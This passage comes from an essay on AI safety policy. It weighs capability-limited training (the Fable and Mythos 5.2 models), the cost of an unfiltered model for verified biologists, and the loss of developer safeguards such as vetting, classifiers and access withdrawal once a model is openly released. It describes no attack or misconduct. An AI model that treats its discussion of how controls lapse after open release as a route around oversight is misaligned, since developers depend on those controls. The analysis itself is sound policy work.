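Lifting a block for verified customers doesn't give them access to knowledge that the model never learned. Fable 5.2 is a small example from outside biology. During training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 at these skills and that related skills, such as programming, did not suffer. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so even a customer who passes every check gets a model with these limits.

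If training a second, unfiltered model for verified biologists cost $500 million, that would be more than the $332 million the biologists in the example lose each year, but the model could pay off if they used it for two years. Continuing to train the filtered model on the withheld text would be cheaper, but nobody has shown that a text model trained this way would match one trained on everything from the start.

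Once a model is openly released, its developer can no longer vet users, enforce classifiers and fallbacks, or withdraw access from someone who turns out to be dangerous. Token Inoculation also depends on the provider's control of the model. The next-best safeguard is therefore a narrower filter or a decision not to release the model openly. Keeping the model closed would exclude hospitals and security teams that need to keep their data on their own machines.

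A filtered open model would cause the least loss if verified users could use an unfiltered closed model for the few tasks the filtered one cannot do. A virologist with that option would have a low k. A clinic that could not send patient data to an outside company would still bear the full loss.
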